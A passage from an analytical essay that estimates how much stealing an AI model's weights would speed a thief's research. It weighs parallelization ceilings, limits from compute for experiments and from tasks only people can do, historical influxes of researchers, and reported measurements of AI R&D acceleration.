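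The faster the thief can put its discoveries to use, the sooner it becomes inaccurate to treat the theft as a one-time increase in research labor. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time. Because a training run takes perhaps three months, a thief that has the model to itself for four months might finish only one before the advantage ends. Software that runs the existing model more efficiently takes much less time to deploy. In the four-month example, the thief's software ends up 1.85 times as good as it would have been without the theft. If all of that gain went into running more copies, research labor would be 85 percent higher than the calculation assumes. The one-time treatment therefore works for the first few weeks after almost any theft, and for the first few months if the thief's discoveries mainly help to train its next model. Over several years,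 it works only if the thief never uses its own improvements to expand its AI workforce.

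## Whether a very large jump in researchers works as the model assumes

Even in those first weeks, the formulas may be wrong if the theft is very large, because they multiply the thief's pace of progress by m^λ however large m gets. With λ at 0.5, a millionfold increase in research labor makes progress a thousand times as fast. If β is also 0.5, a laboratory that normally triples its software in a year would then do so in about 12 hours. No laboratory could do that when a single training run takes perhaps three months.

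Counting AI researchers by tokens can easily give an m in the hundreds or thousands. The published estimates of λ come from research forces that grew gradually, so they cannot show whether the same exponent holds after such a jump. There may be a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. The new researchers may also run short of other things they need, such as computing power for experiments.

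### A ceiling on usable researchers

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that existing technology limits how many researchers can contribute at any given time. Trammell's example is a factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. It could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined the team, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps people or machines divide up research, coordinate it and combine the results. On this account, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

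AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory do more runs at the same time, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each run shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's plans, learn from one another's results and agree on which directions to pursue. Trammell gives Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of a technology that helps with this coordination.

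A λ below 1 allows for some duplication, but it never makes extra researchers useless. With λ at 0.5, a thief can always double its pace by quadrupling its research labor. With a ceiling, researchers beyond a certain number add nothing until the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that the number of researchers limited progress more than the ceiling did. If so, historical data contain little evidence about the ceiling, because the number of researchers rarely reached it. A thief that gained a hundred times as much research labor overnight might reach it on the first day. Its ceiling could also be lower than the victim's, because the weight file does not include the software the victim uses to coordinate its agents.

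The next table shows how a ceiling changes the effect of a theft that multiplies research labor by 100. As before, the thief's research labor would triple every year without the theft, and λ is 0.5. In the version with a ceiling, the thief can at first use only ten times the research labor it had before the theft, and that limit rises tenfold each year. After almost two years, the thief can use all of its research labor.

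| Years after the theft | Growth multiple, no ceiling | Growth multiple, with a ceiling | Lead in years, no ceiling | Lead in years, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Long run | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

With the ceiling, the burst starts much lower and lasts longer. From the first year on, the thief grows faster than it would without a ceiling, because it has made fewer discoveries and so has easier problems left. The long-run lead is the same, but the thief takes longer to reach it, and an equally good open model may come out first.

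A ceiling that rises more slowly makes the lead itself smaller. If the ceiling only tripled each year, as fast as the thief's own labor, a hundredfold theft would never help more than a tenfold one, and the lead would be 2.1 years. If the ceiling never rose, the thief's own growing workforce would have reached it after 2.1 years even without the theft, and the lead would settle at about ten months.

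### Why AI researchers may be easier to use in large numbers

Trammell gives several reasons to expect AI researchers to be less limited in this way than people. New copies of a model can start with the same weights and background information as existing copies. They can share code and records of experiments without years of training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at once, and a thief would get much of this benefit by stealing the model. But the ceiling would still be finite, and a workforce that grew fast enough would eventually reach it.

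Automated researchers may also develop better judgment about which experiments to run, often called research taste, much faster than people can. Better judgment speeds up research without adding researchers, so a ceiling on their number matters less. A thief that never improves the stolen model gets only the judgment the model already has.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell calls this a severe limitation today, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can retrain models in ways they cannot retrain people. A thief with the weights could try this too, but would need people who knew how to retrain the model.

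Trammell claims only that the ceiling could noticeably slow AI research, and that hardly anyone has studied it. A ceiling seems certain to exist, given how long training runs take, but no one knows whether it is at ten times a laboratory's present research labor or ten thousand times. For most thefts, whether the ceiling matters depends on how high it is.

### When experiments do not keep up

Suppose a research project takes three days, one for the researchers' own work and two for waiting on experiments. If ten times as many researchers cut the researchers' work to a tenth of a day, the project takes 2.1 days, and the laboratory works 1.43 times as fast. With a million times as many researchers, it works 1.5 times as fast, because the experiments still take two days.

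This project uses an elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments of 0.5. With any value below 1, a fixed supply of experiments eventually limits output, however many researchers are added. With a value of 1 or more, there is no limit, because researchers can make up for missing experiments, for example by designing the ones they run more carefully or trying ideas at small scale first.

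The next table gives total research input after a theft that raises research labor while the computing power for experiments stays on its old path. It assumes that computing power makes up two thirds of research spending before the theft, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
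| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 20 | 166,000 |

These figures replace m in the burst formulas. With an elasticity of 0.5 and all inputs otherwise tripling every year, a theft that multiplies research labor by 100 gives a long-run lead of a little over four months instead of 4.2 years. With an elasticity of 2.58, the lead is 2.7 years.

The table overstates the gain for a laboratory that steals the model but has no spare chips, because such a laboratory would have to take computing power away from experiments to run it. If the laboratory used half of its research chips to run the model and its research labor rose tenfold, total research input would fall by about a quarter with an elasticity of 0.5, so it would be better off not using the model. With an elasticity of 2.58, research input would still rise 2.6-fold.

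In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated the value 2.58 from AI companies' spending decisions, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power and researchers can easily replace each other, the companies should have responded by buying far more computing power per employee, and they did. Each 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in research computing power per employee.

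The same spending leads to a different estimate if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. This is why Whitfill and Wu's other estimate is −0.10.

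Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of full-scale experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. There is also evidence against the first estimate. If total computing power were what mattered, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but it changed it completely.

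If the theft multiplies research labor by 100, total research input is no higher than before under one estimate and 20 times as high under the other. The true figure is probably in between, because researchers can learn a good deal from small experiments but some methods work only at large scale. The estimate of −0.10 also assumes that researchers don't get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If the stolen model were unusually good at this, experiments would hold the thief back less.

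### Tasks that only people can do

A stolen model may be able to do only some of the work of research. The October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and the rest of which only people can. Let a be the share that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, then even with unlimited AI labor, total research labor cannot exceed

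(human researchers) / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

The paper's main value for σ is 0.61. At that value, a laboratory whose AI can do half of all research tasks can have at most 5.9 times the research labor of its human staff, and one whose AI can do 90 percent of them can have at most 367 times. The next table applies the paper's formula to a laboratory that used no AI before the theft. The first column counts everyone, as the formula for m does, and the others show how much research labor the thief gets in practice.

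| Human and AI researchers, compared with the human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 68 times | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.9 times | 364 times | 92,000 times |

If the stolen AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, a theft that multiplies the thief's research labor by ten works exactly as the simple model assumes. The thief's human researchers are then a tenth of the workforce, which is enough to do the remaining tenth of the tasks. If the theft nominally multiplies labor by a million, almost all of that increase is lost because there are far too few people to do the tasks the AI can't.

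The limit depends heavily on σ. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is 10 times the human staff if σ is 0, but more than 760,000 times if σ is 0.83. No direct estimate of σ exists. The value 0.61 comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, which gives a range of 0.17 to 0.83. Other models of AI and growth use 0.5 or 0.67. All of these values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in the whole economy, and AI research may be quite different.

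Nobody has a full list of research tasks either, so the paper infers a from METR's measurements of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. With σ at 0.61, one doubling raises the limit about tenfold. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a thief that already has more copies than it can use would gain more from stealing a model four months newer than from any number of extra chips. But METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and the research tasks left to people may be the ones that have neither.

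*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to other kinds of research. (This is not the Jones who developed the semi-endogenous growth model.) In any field, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. A thief could therefore get very different results from the same model in software and in chip design, even if ideas got harder to find at the same rate in both.

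*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out computing power for experiments, while Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research during the period they study. A thief could face both shortages, and the more severe one would matter more.

### Sudden arrivals of researchers in the past

A few fields have suddenly gained researchers for reasons unrelated to their own progress. Borjas and Doran (2012) studied one such case in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. After the collapse, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and over 300 of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had been strong in some specialties and weak in others, so Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose work did not.

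The Americans in the overlapping specialties published less than before. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

This result looks more like the effect of a missing input than a measurement of λ. More mathematicians produced about the same amount of mathematics, which taken at face value implies a λ close to 0, but the number of university posts and the space in journals did not grow with the number of mathematicians. Some Americans lost out in competition for jobs, which has little to do with duplicated work. Copies of a stolen model need chips rather than university posts, and they could crowd out a laboratory's experiments much as the newcomers crowded out other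 mathematicians.

Chemists who fled Nazi Germany had a more positive effect. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patents in the fields of Jewish chemists who moved to the United States with patents in the fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, the study also used the fields of all the chemists whom the Nazis had dismissed, wherever they went, and still found a substantial effect.

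Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to these fields. Existing inventors did not become noticeably more productive. If output per inventor stayed about the same as their number rose, total output rose roughly in proportion, which implies a λ near 1. But the newcomers may have been better or worse inventors than those already there, and some of them would have invented something else if they had stayed in their old fields. Patents also vary greatly in value. The comparison covers decades, long enough for laboratories and companies to expand to accommodate the new arrivals, whereas a thief would want results within months.

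The difference between the two cases fits the idea of complementary inputs. American chemistry could grow to make use of the émigrés, while mathematics had a fairly fixed number of posts. Both groups were small compared with the American research forces they joined, so neither case tests anything close to a hundredfold jump.

East Germany's industrial espionage was a theft of ideas. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) compared records of the information East German informants supplied between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industry. They found that the gap narrowed more in industries where more information came in. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the espionage.

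Stolen documents raise A, not L, so the study gives no estimate of λ. It also can't show how fast the effect of a single theft fades, because the spies kept stealing for two decades. It supports some earlier arguments about who benefits. Industries closer to the West German technological frontier gained more, as one would expect if a thief needs its own knowledge to use what it steals. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality pieces of information.

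### What AI companies have measured

AI companies are now adding research labor faster than any of these historical fields did. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research computing power used for coding models rose 100-fold, while the tokens used by its internal agents rose roughly 22-fold. If m had risen 100-fold, even a λ of 0.5 would have made OpenAI's research ten times as fast.

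But m rose far less than that. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so the coding models must have started with less than 1 percent of research computing power, and a large proportional increase from such a small base need not change the total much. OpenAI later reported that until June its agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked. If an agent-workday counts as a day of human work, the rise to 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August roughly doubled research labor. With λ at 0.5, that would make research a little over 40 percent faster.

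OpenAI has not published a measure of research speed to compare with this, so its figures do not yield an estimate of λ. It says the usage figures alone do not measure progress. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but computing power had also grown, so the record cannot be attributed entirely to the agents. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

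Code output at Anthropic gives a rough test of whether such a bottleneck already exists. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck, even unlimited coding speed could increase the amount of useful code only by a limited amount. For example, if researchers had spent half their time on other work, the amount of useful code could at most double. A larger increase in code output would mean either that the bottleneck was not strict or that some of the extra code was of little use, which is quite possible once code takes little effort to write. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

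The best evidence on the speed of progress itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

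On that guess, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI multiplied Anthropic's research labor by four, as its engineers' reports suggest, λ is about 0.4. If those reports are too optimistic and the true multiple is two, λ is about 0.8. These are rough bounds, and both may be too low because METR compares average speeds over many months, during which new discoveries would already have made the remaining problems harder. In the tenfold example, growth falls from 3.16 times the old rate to 1.65 times within a year, so someone who measured it late would infer too small a λ.

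Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is some evidence against a very low ceiling, at least at a company with plenty of chips for experiments. But research labor there has probably grown a few-fold, so a ceiling at 50 times the old level would not be visible yet. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors.

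A direct test would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time. Trammell suggests having them train a small language model more efficiently. Because every group would start from the same point, differences between groups would reflect how well agents work in parallel rather than how fast ideas get harder to find. The experimenters could see how many agents it takes before most of them repeat one another's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination software.

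OpenAI has published a much smaller comparison of this kind, using a GPT‑5.6 setting in which four agents work on a task in parallel. With this setting, the model's score rose from 88.8 to 91.9 percent on command-line tasks, from 90.4 to 92.2 percent on finding information online, and from 71.2 to 74.3 percent on a test of software security. Using four agents instead of one thus removed between 11 and 28 percent of the failures, and the agents also finished sooner. These tasks have definite answers and the model already solved most of them, so the gains may understate what four agents could add to open-ended research. The comparison also doesn't test whether each additional thousand agents would still help a thief with 200,000 copies.
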